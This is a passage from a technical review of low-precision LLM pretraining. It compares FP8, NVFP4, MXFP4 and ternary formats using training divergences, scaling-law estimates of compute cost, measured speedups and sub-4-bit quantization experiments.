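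Many of the corresponding BF16 gradients were smaller than 10⁻¹², so rounding them to zero probably lost little. The zeros appeared mostly in parts of the experts whose weights were already shrinking. Nano's BF16 version developed a similar pattern, but only after about 10 trillion tokens. NVFP4 seems to speed up a process that also occurs in BF16, and the effect on the finished model is unclear.

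### Failures that appear late

The 4-bit run with every layer quantized appeared stable for 300 billion tokens before it diverged. *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs* (Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained in FP8 also diverged late, after about 200 billion tokens, which was longer than earlier FP8 tests had run.

The failure was traced to SwiGLU, a common type of layer that multiplies two different projections of its input. The weights behind some pairs of projections became aligned only over a long run, so no short run would have revealed the problem. After they aligned, the product grew with the square of the input and created outliers too large for FP8. Rescaling these values before rounding solved the problem, and the model then matched its BF16 baseline.

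Hu's NVFP4 run with all 32 blocks in 4 bits completed its 160 billion tokens without diverging, but this is weak evidence of stability because a similar setup failed after 300 billion. Hu's run is also in the range of lengths where Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes had not yet settled.

The gap widened late in training, as the learning rate decayed, in the 12-billion-parameter run and in both of the trillion-token comparisons by Agrusa and colleagues. A likely reason is that a lower learning rate reduces random jitter in the weights, which lowers the loss in every format, but doesn't reduce rounding errors in the forward pass. A 4-bit run that stops before the decay phase, as Hu's did, can therefore look better than it would at the end of a complete schedule.

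Nemotron 3 Ultra diverged twice during training. The first divergence, after about 8 trillion tokens, happened because the engineers had started summing the output layer's gradients in 16-bit BF16 instead of FP32 to save time. Part of this gradient comes from two extra predictions of later tokens, each with a weight of 0.05 in the loss. BF16 is too coarse to add such small amounts to a much larger total, so most of the extra predictions' contribution was lost. Training became stable again after the engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint and to FP32 sums.

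The second divergence, after about 16 trillion tokens, remains unexplained. Switching every tensor to BF16 did not stop it. Going back to the 15-trillion-token point and lowering the learning rate from there helped, and the team shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

The failed switch to BF16 suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not driving the divergence at that moment, but it does not rule out earlier damage. The outputs of Ultra's early layers had started growing abnormally after about 7.5 trillion tokens, and the weights used in the BF16 test had been trained in NVFP4 all along. Without a full BF16 run of the same model, nobody can tell whether training in BF16 from the start would also have diverged.

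### What a loss gap costs in compute

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough conversion from a loss gap into compute. With their original constants, it reads

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a model with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, this gives

L = 1.69 + 0.175 + 0.179 = 2.044 nats

One percent of this is 0.020 nats. Suppose that the 4-bit run ends 1 percent above this loss and that its gap stays the same when it trains for longer. Additional tokens would then have to reduce the last term from 0.179 to 0.159, which takes

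(0.1793/0.1588)^(1/0.28) ≈ 1.54

times as many tokens, and about 1.5 times the compute.

The answer depends heavily on the constants. With the refitted values of Besiroglu and colleagues, the same calculation gives 2.15, because less of the loss in their fit comes from limited data, so adding tokens helps less. Developers could also close the gap by training a larger model on the same number of tokens. This takes about 1.44 times the parameters with either set of constants, but the larger model would cost more to run after training.

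| Loss gap at 8B and 1 trillion tokens | More tokens, original constants | More tokens, refitted constants | Larger model, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.23× | 1.43× | 1.19× |
| 1% | 1.54× | 2.15× | 1.44× |
| 1.5% | 1.95× | 3.48× | 1.77× |

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports an experiment at exactly this model size and run length, so its results can be used to check these calculations. Loss was about 1.5 percent higher than with BF16 when training in NVFP4, and about 2.5 percent higher in MXFP4. Matching NVFP4's loss with MXFP4 took 36 percent more tokens. The formula predicts 54 percent more with the original constants and 115 percent more with the refitted ones. Both predictions are too high, at least for this model and its data, but the original constants come closer.

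For longer runs, converting the gap into extra tokens no longer gives a useful prediction, because a small model gains little from more data after so much training. The 12-billion-parameter model was trained on about 830 tokens per parameter. Closing its 1.5 percent gap would take 3.7 times as many tokens with the original constants and more than 100 times as many with the refitted ones. By the same formula, a model about 1.9 times as large would close the gap, and this is the more realistic measure of the gap.

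### Peak speed and measured speed

Against these costs stands the speed of the hardware. NVIDIA lists 4-bit multiplications at twice the FP8 rate on its GB200 chips and three times the FP8 rate on the GB300. The whole run speeds up by much less, because the rest of each step takes as long as before. Amdahl's law describes this:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that gets faster, and s is the speedup for that share. For example, a 90-hour BF16 run might spend 60 hours on multiplications in linear layers and 30 hours on everything else.

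| Format of the multiplications | Multiplications | Everything else | Total | Speedup over FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 60 h | 30 h | 90 h | |
| FP8 | 30 h | 30 h | 60 h | 1 |
| FP4 on GB200 | 15 h | 30 h | 45 h | 1.33 |
| FP4 on GB300 | 10 h | 30 h | 40 h | 1.5 |

Tripling the speed of the multiplications makes the run only 1.5 times as fast. If 15 percent of the linear layers' work stays in BF16, the total on GB300 rises to 47.5 hours, and the speedup over FP8 falls to 1.26. If the multiplications took no time, the run would still take 30 hours.

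The example leaves out scaling and rounding the numbers and packing them in the order each multiplication needs. If separate programs do these steps, they repeatedly write intermediate results to memory and read them back.

NVFP4's tensor-wide scale causes a delay because the chip must find the largest value in the whole tensor before it can finish rounding any block. MXFP4 has no such scale, so the chip can start sooner. Hu's main contribution is software that combines these steps and overlaps them with the multiplications.

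Hu measured complete training steps on GB200 chips. BF16 processed 18,812 tokens per second per chip. NVIDIA's standard NVFP4 software reached 27,622, a speedup of 1.47, and the fastest custom MXFP4 version reached 37,877, a speedup of 2.01. By Amdahl's law, these speedups are what would result if only 43 percent and 67 percent of the BF16 time, respectively, became four times as fast. Part of the difference between the two comes from other settings, since the custom versions also processed larger batches on each chip.

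The next table combines these speeds with the final training losses of the same recipes. The extra tokens come from the scaling law for 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens, first with the original constants and then with the refitted ones. The last column divides the speedup by the extra tokens to estimate how much faster than BF16 each recipe reaches the same loss.

| Recipe | Speedup over BF16 | Loss gap to BF16 | Extra tokens | Speedup at equal loss |
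|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44 | 0.87% | 1.26× or 1.39× | 1.14 or 1.04 |
| NVFP4 in all blocks | 1.47 | 1.34% | 1.44× or 1.69× | 1.02 or 0.87 |
| MXFP4 with Hadamard transform | 1.98 | 2.11% | 1.81× or 2.40× | 1.10 or 0.83 |
| MXFP4 without Hadamard transform | 2.01 | 6.53% | 9.8× or 170× | 0.21 or 0.01 |

By this estimate, closing the loss gap takes most or all of the time saved. The fastest recipe is by far the worst overall, because its extra speed falls far short of making up for its higher loss.

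The speed measurements are more reliable than the loss measurements, because Hu trained each recipe once and took the final loss from a single batch. The ranking changed on a separate set of texts. MXFP4 with the Hadamard transform had 2.11 percent higher training loss than BF16, but 0.3 percent lower loss on the separate texts. On those texts, the gap between BF16 and the NVFP4 recipe with four BF16 blocks was only 0.3 percent, which would raise the recipe's speedup at equal loss to about 1.3.

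A comparison with FP8 would be less favorable to 4-bit training than one with BF16, since FP8 already captures part of the speedup. In the 47.5-hour example, FP4 is 1.26 times as fast as FP8. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, a loss gap to FP8 of about 0.55 percent would cancel this advantage under the original constants, or about 0.34 percent under the refitted ones. The measured 36 percent more tokens for each percentage point gives a limit of about 0.76 percent. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run had a gap of 1.5 percent, well above all three limits.

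### Benchmark scores and a late switch to higher precision

In response to such calculations, NVIDIA argues that the loss gap hardly affects what the model can do. On most benchmarks, the NVFP4 and FP8 versions of the 12-billion-parameter model scored about the same.

| Benchmark average | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Math | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
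| Code | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |

Only code shows a clear drop, and the engineers suspect noise in the final measurement. The model with 8 billion active parameters also scored about as well on benchmarks as the same model trained in BF16, through up to a trillion tokens of training.

These scores rule out a large loss of ability, but benchmarks are too noisy to settle how much quality 4-bit training loses. When Agrusa and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model three times with the same recipe, its scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, varied by almost 10 percent of their value. In only two of their 12 benchmark comparisons between the older and newer recipes, across both model sizes, was the difference larger than the noise, although the newer recipe had clearly lower loss.

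Even when scores are similar, 4-bit training may reduce quality as much as a large cut in compute would. Training a BF16 model with a third less compute would raise its loss by only about 1 percent, and many benchmarks would not reliably show the difference. A developer who can accept that difference could also shorten the BF16 run, so the fair comparison is between a 4-bit run and a higher-precision run shortened to take the same time.

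Switching to higher precision late in training is the stronger reply because it narrows the loss gap itself. In the 12-billion-parameter run, the engineers switched from NVFP4 to BF16 after 8.2 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens, and the final loss matched the FP8 baseline. Switching only the forward pass at the same point reduced the gap from 1.5 to 0.5 percent and put about 6 percent of all computation into BF16. In the 47.5-hour example, this would add about two and a half hours, leaving the run still 1.2 times as fast as FP8. Switching in the last 1 percent of training recovered less, probably because the learning rate was too low by then for the weights to adjust.

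For the larger Nemotron 3 Super, engineers switched a copy of the model to MXFP8 at 19 trillion tokens, one trillion before the learning rate began to fall, and trained it for another 1.6 trillion tokens. The loss improved, but no benchmark showed a lasting gain, so they completed the main model in NVFP4. The test ended early in the decay phase, before most of the period in which the smaller model's gap had widened, so it is weak evidence of how much a switch would have helped by the end of training.

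### Precision in reinforcement learning

After pretraining, many models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and learn from the scores of their answers. One program usually generates the answers, and another computes the weight updates. The two round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, but the basic update rule assumes they are identical. Small differences can build up over a long answer. If the probabilities differ by 0.1 percent per token, always in the same direction, the probabilities of a 1,000-token answer differ by a factor of 2.7.

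For the Nemotron 3 models, NVIDIA corrected for such discrepancies with masked importance sampling, which uses the ratio of the two probabilities to reweight tokens or drop them from the update. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) identified rounding in BF16 as the main cause of the mismatch. They found that switching to FP16, which rounds more finely because it has three more mantissa bits, made training more stable.

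Reinforcement learning spends much of its compute on generating answers, so generating them in 4 bits while computing updates in BF16 would save time. But because FP4 has a single mantissa bit, this would also tend to widen the numerical mismatch between generation and updates. Loss gaps in pretraining do not capture this effect, so a 4-bit recipe that works there still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

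## Scaling laws for the best number of bits

Halving the bits per number reduces the compute needed for each operation but makes the model slightly worse. If the harm to the model grows faster than the compute saved, an intermediate precision gives the lowest loss for a given compute budget. Three research groups have estimated this precision by training hundreds of small models and fitting a formula to their losses. Their estimates range from 4 to 8 bits. NVIDIA's long 4-bit training runs came later, so they can be used to test all three estimates.

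### Fewer bits as fewer parameters

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models with 30 million to 220 million parameters on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens. In the forward pass, they rounded the weights, the layer inputs and the stored attention values (the KV cache) to integers of 3 to 12 bits, separately and in combination. Fewer bits raised the loss in much the same way as fewer parameters would. Their law therefore keeps the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues but replaces N with an effective parameter count:

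N_eff = N · f_w · f_a · f_kv, where each f = 1 − e^(n − P/γ)

P is the number of bits, and the constants n and γ differ between weights (w), layer inputs (a) and the KV cache (kv). Each factor approaches 1 as P grows. The paper's main text leaves out the offset n for simplicity, but the best number of bits depends on it.

For the cost of training, the law assumes that half the bits means half the price:

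C = (6/16) · N · D · P

At 16 bits this is the usual 6ND. Replacing N with N_eff/f, where f is the product of the three factors, gives

C = (6/16) · N_eff · D · P/f

The loss depends only on N_eff and D, so the best precision is the one with the smallest P/f. That ratio does not depend on the budget or the model size, so the same number of bits is best for every budget.

With the fitted constants, the factors at 4 bits are

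- weights: 1 − e^(0.304 − 4/2.675) = 0.70
- layer inputs: 1 − e^(1.407 − 4/2.210) = 0.33
- KV cache: 1 − e^(2.419 − 4/0.958) = 0.83

Their product is 0.19, so a 4-bit model with 8 billion parameters would be equivalent to a full-precision model with about 1.5 billion. The last column of the table shows f divided by P, compared with its value at 16 bits.

| Bits | Effective share of parameters, f | Value of a given budget, 16 bits = 1 |
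|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 1.64 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1 |

The paper's estimate that 7 to 8 bits are optimal comes from this tradeoff. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the compute per operation, but the model would need 4.3 times as many parameters to make up for the lost quality.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with five larger models in floating-point formats, all trained on 16 billion tokens. They gave the models with fewer bits more parameters, so that each run used the same compute under their formula. The 6-bit model, with 1.17 billion parameters, reached the lowest loss, 2.997, followed by the 8-bit model at 3.009. The 4-bit model had the highest loss, 3.233, even though it had 1.76 billion parameters and the 32-bit model had only 220 million.

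If the developer has already fixed the number of parameters, adding bits is the only way to raise N_eff, and the best precision instead grows with the logarithm of the compute budget. This suggests that a small model trained for a very long time should use more bits than a large one.

### A law with a critical data size

*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and three universities, reports that the formula of Kumar and colleagues fits poorly for very short floating-point numbers. The researchers trained 366 models, most of them with 41 million to 679 million parameters, on 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. They varied the exponent bits x, the mantissa bits m and the number b of values that share a scale factor. Their law adds a fourth term to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

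L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + (D^β/N^α) · log₂ b / (K · (x + 0.5)^3.19 · (m + 0.5)^2.95)

In the Capybara law, K is a constant, α is 0.237 and β is 0.516. An extra exponent bit improves the model slightly more than an extra mantissa bit. The best 4-, 8- and 16-bit formats are E2M1, E4M3 and BF16, which chips already use.

The new element is the factor D^β in the fourth term, which makes the damage from rounding grow with the amount of training. Ten times as many tokens make it 3.3 times as large, while the ordinary data term, B/D^β, shrinks. The sum of these two terms is smallest when they are equal, and the number of tokens at which this happens is the critical data size. Training on more tokens than this makes the model worse.

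For a model with 1 billion parameters, the paper puts the critical data size at 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4. It suggests starting a run in low precision and adding bits later, which resembles the late switch to BF16 that NVIDIA tried.

If compute is again proportional to the number of bits, the best precision under the law is between 4 and 8 bits for budgets from 10²¹ to 10³¹ operations. With the fitted constants, the optimum rises slowly with the budget, from about 5.0 bits at 10²⁴ operations to 5.6 at 10²⁶. Blackwell chips run 6-bit formats no faster than 8-bit ones, so the practical choice on current hardware is still between 4 and 8 bits.

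The experiments behind the law also quantized less than full 4-bit training does. The researchers first measured which of the six inputs to a layer's matrix multiplications were least affected by rounding, and then quantized only three of them: the weights in both the forward and backward passes, and the layer inputs in the product that gives the weight gradient. Every multiplication therefore kept one input in higher precision, which prevents a chip from running it at the 4-bit rate.

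### Efficiency multiplied by speed

The law in *Quartet* describes two separate kinds of damage. Castro and colleagues write it as

L = E + (A/(N · eff_N)^α + B/(D · eff_D)^β)^c

where c is one more fitted exponent. Rounding in the forward pass lowers the parameter efficiency eff_N, and rounding in the backward pass lowers the data efficiency eff_D. For their own MXFP4 method, which quantizes both inputs of all three products, they found eff_N = 0.64 and eff_D = 0.94. They fitted the underlying law on models of 30 million to 200 million parameters, trained on 25 to 800 tokens per parameter.

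These two numbers lead to a simple test. Suppose a 4-bit run is s times as fast as an 8-bit run. In the same time it can do s times as many operations, and each is worth eff_N · eff_D as much. If the developer is free to choose both N and D, 4-bit training wins when

s · eff_N · eff_D > 1

For Quartet the efficiencies multiply to 0.60, so 4-bit training has to be at least 1.66 times as fast as 8-bit training. If halving the bits doubles the speed, s = 2, which is enough. On an RTX 5090, a consumer version of Blackwell, the researchers measured training speedups over FP8 of up to about 1.8, which is barely enough, but they got that figure by timing single layers and adding up the times. When they ran the forward pass of a complete 7-billion-parameter model, the speedup was at most 1.41, while their layer timings had suggested up to 2.4 for large models. In the whole training run described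 earlier, FP4 was 1.26 times as fast as FP8, well below the threshold.

Castro and colleagues base their claim that FP4 "can be optimal" on a somewhat different comparison, between models that take the same time to run. A forward pass that is twice as fast allows twice as many parameters in that time, and 2 × 0.64 is 1.28, so the 4-bit model is effectively larger. The extra size helps most for models trained far past the Chinchilla ratio, because their remaining loss comes mainly from their limited size. Castro and colleagues' fit places Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, two widely used model families, in the region where 4 bits are best.

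Kumar and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about models trained for a long time. They held the number of parameters fixed, whereas Castro and colleagues let the model grow as they used fewer bits per number. A developer who cares about the cost of running a model has more reason to fix that cost than the parameter count. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, which explains that an 8-bit model is larger than a 16-bit model with the same running cost and reaches a lower loss.

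### Why 4 bits can mean different things

How much quality a model loses depends on the quantization method as well as the number of bits. Castro and colleagues applied their law to LUQ, an older 4-bit integer method, and found efficiencies of 0.50 for parameters and 0.15 for data. LUQ training would have to run about 13 times as fast as FP8 training to break even, compared with 1.66 times for Quartet. Changing only how the forward pass rounds to MXFP4 raised the parameter efficiency from 0.44 to 0.65.

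Kumar and colleagues used a quantizer that was crude by current standards. It rounded to integers, which are evenly spaced and so suit data with many small values and a few large ones less well than floating-point numbers do. It also used one scale factor for all the layer inputs in a tensor, so a single outlier could make the rounding of all of them less accurate.

In their formula, the layer inputs account for most of the damage at 4 bits. If the inputs tolerated rounding as well as the weights do, and attention stayed in BF16 as in NVIDIA's runs, the optimum under the same formula would be about 5 bits, and 4 bits would rank ahead of 8. Better scaling of the inputs would provide part of that tolerance. When the researchers gave each input channel its own scale, the loss improved, but the inputs remained more sensitive to rounding than weights with equally fine scales.

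The estimated optimum depends just as much on the assumption that halving the number of bits doubles training speed. The GB200's peak speed fits this assumption and the GB300's rises by more, but complete training steps speed up much less, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. Correcting for this would raise the estimated optimum, while correcting for a crude quantizer would lower it, so the true optimum could be higher or lower than 7 to 8 bits.

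### Checking the laws against a 10-trillion-token run

The next table uses each law's published constants to extend all three laws to NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model, with its 10 trillion training tokens and FP8 baseline. The last column converts the loss gap into an equivalent reduction in parameters. For the measured run, this conversion uses the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, for which the original and refitted constants give almost the same answer.

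| Source | Loss gap, 4 bits against 8 | Effective share of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 1.8% | 0.23 |
| Capybara law | 5.3% | 0.23 |
| Castro and colleagues | 2.0% | 0.64 (and 0.94 of the data) |
| NVIDIA's measurement | slightly above 1.5% | about 0.6 |

The Capybara law clearly fails here. It puts this model's critical data size at about 1.2 trillion tokens and predicts that the loss would then rise by more than 2 percent before the end of the run, but the 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1 percent of the FP8 model's for 8 trillion tokens. The law also implies about three times as much damage in this run as in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, yet NVIDIA reported a gap of about 1.5 percent for both.

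The rounding method is a likelier explanation than short runs, since some of the paper's runs reached more than 2,000 tokens per parameter. The researchers rounded to nearest in the backward pass, so biased errors could build up, whereas NVIDIA rounded the gradients stochastically and kept some layers in BF16. A critical data size may therefore be a property of a particular training recipe rather than of FP4 itself.

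The formula of Kumar and colleagues predicts a loss gap close to the measured one, but this is probably luck. Their fit puts the unavoidable loss E at 2.76 nats, which leaves only about 0.05 nats that a larger model or more data could remove. A gap of 1.8 percent is very large on that scale. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with its original constants, leaves about 0.25 nats, so the same gap corresponds to far fewer parameters. The two values of E are not directly comparable because the studies used different text, but runs with at most 220 million parameters can hardly determine E precisely. Kumar and colleagues warn that their constants are unlikely to be useful elsewhere and that the trends matter more.

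*Quartet* comes closest to the measured share of parameters and overestimates the loss gap only somewhat, even though its law also comes from very small models. Its predictions should be slightly pessimistic, because the law describes MXFP4 in every linear layer, while NVIDIA used the finer NVFP4 format and exempted some layers.

These results don't settle whether 4-bit training is better than FP8. With an effective share of 0.6, a 4-bit run must be about 1.7 times as fast as an FP8 run to match it, but the speedup in the whole-run example was only 1.26. If the gap for a 12-billion-parameter model were only 0.4 percent, the share would be about 0.86, and a speedup of 1.16 would be enough. NVIDIA estimated a gap that small for Nemotron 3 Ultra, but only from short BF16 continuations. The best precision for leading models thus depends on a gap that nobody has measured with a full baseline.

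### Rounding a finished model

A model trained in BF16 and rounded afterwards cannot adapt to the rounding, which does more damage the longer the model was trained.

Kumar and colleagues rounded the weights of their finished 16-bit models to between 3 and 6 bits. The loss this added grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and was smaller for larger models. In their smallest models, it eventually grew faster than further training lowered the 16-bit model's loss, so training for longer made the rounded model worse. Rounding to nearest and two more sophisticated methods all showed the same pattern. At 8 bits, it would take an unrealistically large amount of data before further training made the rounded model worse. The effect becomes noticeable at about 5 bits, and then only in models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter.

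A larger study found nearly the same dependence on training length. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, used the Pythia models, whose developers had published checkpoints from throughout training. They took 20 checkpoints from each of six models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on up to 206 billion tokens. Including tests with other methods and model families, they produced more than 1,500 rounded models. Their fit for the extra loss in nats is

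ΔL = 0.017 · D^0.525 / (N^0.226 · P^5.50)

Training on ten times as many tokens multiplies the extra loss by 3.3, while having ten times as many parameters reduces it by about 40 percent. Going from 4 bits to 3 makes the extra loss almost five times as large.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so the same disturbance destroys more of it. Ouyang and colleagues instead point to how much the weights change during training. Early on, weights move a lot between checkpoints, and a model that works despite these changes can also tolerate rounding. Later, the changes are tiny, and rounding can push a weight well outside its recent range. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tests them directly.

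Extrapolating from these fits is risky. Ouyang and colleagues predict that 4-bit rounding would raise the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model by 0.2 nats after about 17 trillion training tokens, more than 80 times as many as in their longest run. The formula above gives 0.26 nats for the same case. The two figures differ because the prediction came from a separate fit to only the 4-bit results. Ouyang and colleagues also expected models trained in 2025 and 2026 to reach 100 trillion tokens, at which point 2-bit and 3-bit rounding would severely degrade them. NVIDIA's two largest Nemotron 3 models, from 2026, were trained on 20 trillion and 25 trillion tokens.

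Low-precision training partly remedies this problem. Kumar and colleagues found that models trained with fewer bits degraded less when rounded later. Castro and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its perplexity was 16.40 when trained in BF16, 18.19 when the BF16 model was rounded to MXFP4, and 17.77 when trained in 4 bits with Quartet. Rounding after training therefore raised the loss by 0.10 nats, and training in 4 bits raised it by 0.08. A developer who plans to run the model in 4 bits would see some increase in loss even after training in BF16, so comparing the 4-bit model with the unrounded BF16 model overstates the harm from 4-bit training.

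### Dettmers's claim that quantization had reached its limit

Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, who had developed several quantization methods, welcomed the work of Kumar and colleagues when it first appeared in November 2024. According to The Decoder's *Scaling laws for precision*, he called it "the most important paper in a long time" and said it clearly showed that the field had reached the limits of quantization. He thought even 8-bit training was running into trouble for models as large as Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. He saw these limits and the physical limits of hardware as a "perfect storm" for the end of scaling. The few options he saw left included larger data centers, specialized models and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one.

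This has been a poor forecast of where training precision would stop. Less than a year later, NVIDIA reported its 4-bit training run on 10 trillion tokens, and in 2026 it trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, mostly in NVFP4. The fitted trend, which Dettmers had treated as about the most robust evidence available, described one simple way of rounding, and better methods lowered the limit.

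His broader point, that little efficiency remained to be gained, has held up better. In the 90-hour example, moving the multiplications from BF16 to FP8 saves 30 hours. Moving them from FP8 to FP4 on the same chip saves another 15, but the developer must use part of that time to make up for a higher loss.

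## Training below four bits

Information theory sets a lower limit on the rounding error for any number of bits. Experiments that train small models at fewer than 4 bits show how much of that error a network can tolerate.

### The smallest possible rounding error

Suppose a set of numbers follows a normal distribution with variance σ², as weights and layer inputs roughly do after a Hadamard transform. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, gives the smallest mean squared error that any method can reach with R bits per number:

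D = σ² · 2^(−2R)

Removing one bit multiplies this error by four. Among distributions with the same variance, the normal distribution has the highest limit, so it is the hardest case.

Reaching the limit requires a code that rounds very many numbers jointly. Chips use scalar quantizers, which round each number separately and do worse even if the values they round to are chosen optimally. The table compares the two for a variance of 1.

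| Bits per number | Available values | Smallest possible error | Best scalar quantizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.016 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.063 | 0.118 |
| 1.58 | 3 | 0.111 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.363 |

The 1.58 bits are log₂ 3, the information in a choice among three values. With one bit, the best scalar quantizer rounds every number to +0.80σ or −0.80σ, and the mean squared error is more than a third of the variance.

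The limit also shows how much better coding could still improve 4-bit formats. NVFP4 uses 4.5 bits per number and has an error of 0.009 with rounding to nearest. A perfect code would need 3.4 bits for the same error, saving only about one bit, and a chip would have to decode the numbers before multiplying them.

All of this concerns the rounding error in each number, which does not bound a model's quality because the weights adapt to the rounding during training. The number of bits does limit how much a model can store. For example, 8 billion ternary weights hold at most 12.7 billion bits, or about 1.6 gigabytes.

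### How ternary training works

A ternary weight is −α, 0 or α, where α is a scale that many weights share. The best-known ternary method is BitNet b1.58, which researchers at Microsoft introduced in 2024. Veldanda (2026), in *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict*, gives the rounding rule as

α = mean of |W|

W_q = α · clip(round(W/α), −1, 1)

Here clip replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. For the weights (0.9, −0.3, 0.1, −0.7), α is 0.5. Dividing by α gives (1.8, −0.6, 0.2, −1.4), rounding and clipping give (1, −1, 0, −1), and multiplying by α gives the final weights (0.5, −0.5, 0, −0.5). If the weights follow a normal distribution, the rule turns 31 percent of them into zeros and splits the rest evenly between α and −α. The mean squared error is then 0.26, compared with 0.19 for the best ternary quantizer.

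Rounding creates a problem for the backward pass. The rounding function is a staircase, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and exact gradients would never change any weight. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which treats the derivative of the rounding step as 1:

∂L/∂W ≈ ∂L/∂W_q

The optimizer computes the gradient for the rounded weight and applies it to a full-precision master weight. In the example, the weight of 0.1 rounds to zero in the forward pass until updates push its master copy past 0.25, half of α. It then rounds to 0.5. The master weight and AdamW's two running averages take 12 bytes per weight in FP32, so ternary training saves little memory.

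BitNet b1.58 rounds the layer inputs to 8 bits. Multiplying an input by a ternary weight means adding, subtracting or skipping that input, and the sum is multiplied by α once at the end. The weights take about a tenth of the memory of BF16 weights. A finished model therefore needs fewer resources to run, especially when it generates text, because the chip has to read all the weights again for every new token.

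Training benefits much less. The weights in XW are ternary, but current graphics chips can't multiply them by 8-bit inputs any faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. GWᵀ multiplies the weights by a high-precision gradient, and XᵀG contains no weights.

In the 90-hour BF16 example, the forward pass accounts for 20 of the 60 hours of multiplications. Running it at the 8-bit rate saves 10 hours, so the run takes 80 hours, compared with 60 if all three products use FP8. Even if the forward pass took no time, the run would take 70 hours.

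Even after training, a ternary model does not automatically run faster. In *TernaryLM*, Nargund and Shukla (2026) trained a ternary model with 132 million parameters and ran it with standard GPU software. Memory use fell from 1,197 megabytes in FP32 to 498, but the time per token barely changed, from 9.52 milliseconds to 9.41. A larger speedup would require software or hardware designed for ternary numbers.

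### Weights and layer inputs at one to four bits

Rounding layer inputs to as few bits as the weights would let a chip do the whole forward multiplication at very low precision. In *Boosting Entropy with Bell Box Quantization*, Yang and Aamodt (2026) trained Llama-type models with the weights and inputs of all linear layers at 1, 2, 3 or 4 bits. The models had 95 million to 300 million parameters and trained on 3 billion to 20 billion tokens. The backward pass stayed in high precision.

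Their method, BBQ, abandons the goal of keeping each rounded number close to the original. It works in three steps:

1. Apply a Hadamard transform and divide by the root mean square, so that the numbers roughly follow a standard normal distribution.
2. Replace each number with its percentile, a value between 0 and 1.
3. Divide this range into equal intervals, one for each available value.

As a result, the method uses every value about equally often. With 2 bits, the values are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, times a scale that the model learns. The top quarter of the numbers all become 1.5. For example, 0.7 and 2.5 both fall in this quarter, so the difference between them disappears.

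The next table shows the results for the 300-million-parameter model. The last column compares each low-bit run's compute with the compute a full-precision run would need to reach the same loss, estimated by interpolating between Yang and Aamodt's full-precision models of different sizes. The lower figure counts all parameters, and the higher one excludes the embeddings.

| Bits for weights and inputs | Perplexity | Loss gap to full precision | Compute relative to an equally good full-precision run |
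|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 15.43 | | 1 |
| 4 | 16.10 | 1.6% | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 16.90 | 3.3% | 1.9 to 2.3 |
| 2 | 19.75 | 9.0% | 5.6 to 8.4 |

A 2-bit run would therefore have to be four to six times as fast as a 4-bit run to reach the same loss in the same time. Halving the number of bits is very unlikely to provide that much speedup. A 3-bit run would have to be at least 1.4 times as fast as a 4-bit run, slightly more than the 4/3 ratio of their bits. These estimates come from single runs of small models, but the 2-bit estimate would have to be far too high to change the conclusion.

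The largest 1-bit model had 200 million parameters and a perplexity of 38.27, compared with 17.93 in full precision. A full-precision model with 95 million parameters reached 24.75 on less than a third of the tokens.

Networks adapt to coarse rounding. Each bit removed quadruples the smallest possible rounding error, but for the 300-million-parameter model, going from 4 bits to 3 roughly doubled the extra loss, and going from 3 to 2 multiplied it by 2.7. The adaptation did not improve with model size. The extra loss at 2 bits was 0.24 nats for the two smallest models and 0.25 for the two largest. Because total loss falls as models grow, the extra loss rose from 7.4 to 9.0 percent of the total.

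Better rounding methods can still bring large gains at these precisions. Yang and Aamodt also trained small GPT models with several 2-bit methods. The full-precision perplexity was 25. BBQ reached 34.4, four other methods were between 35.6 and 40.1, and a 2-bit version of NormalFloat, a format Dettmers helped develop, ended at 247.

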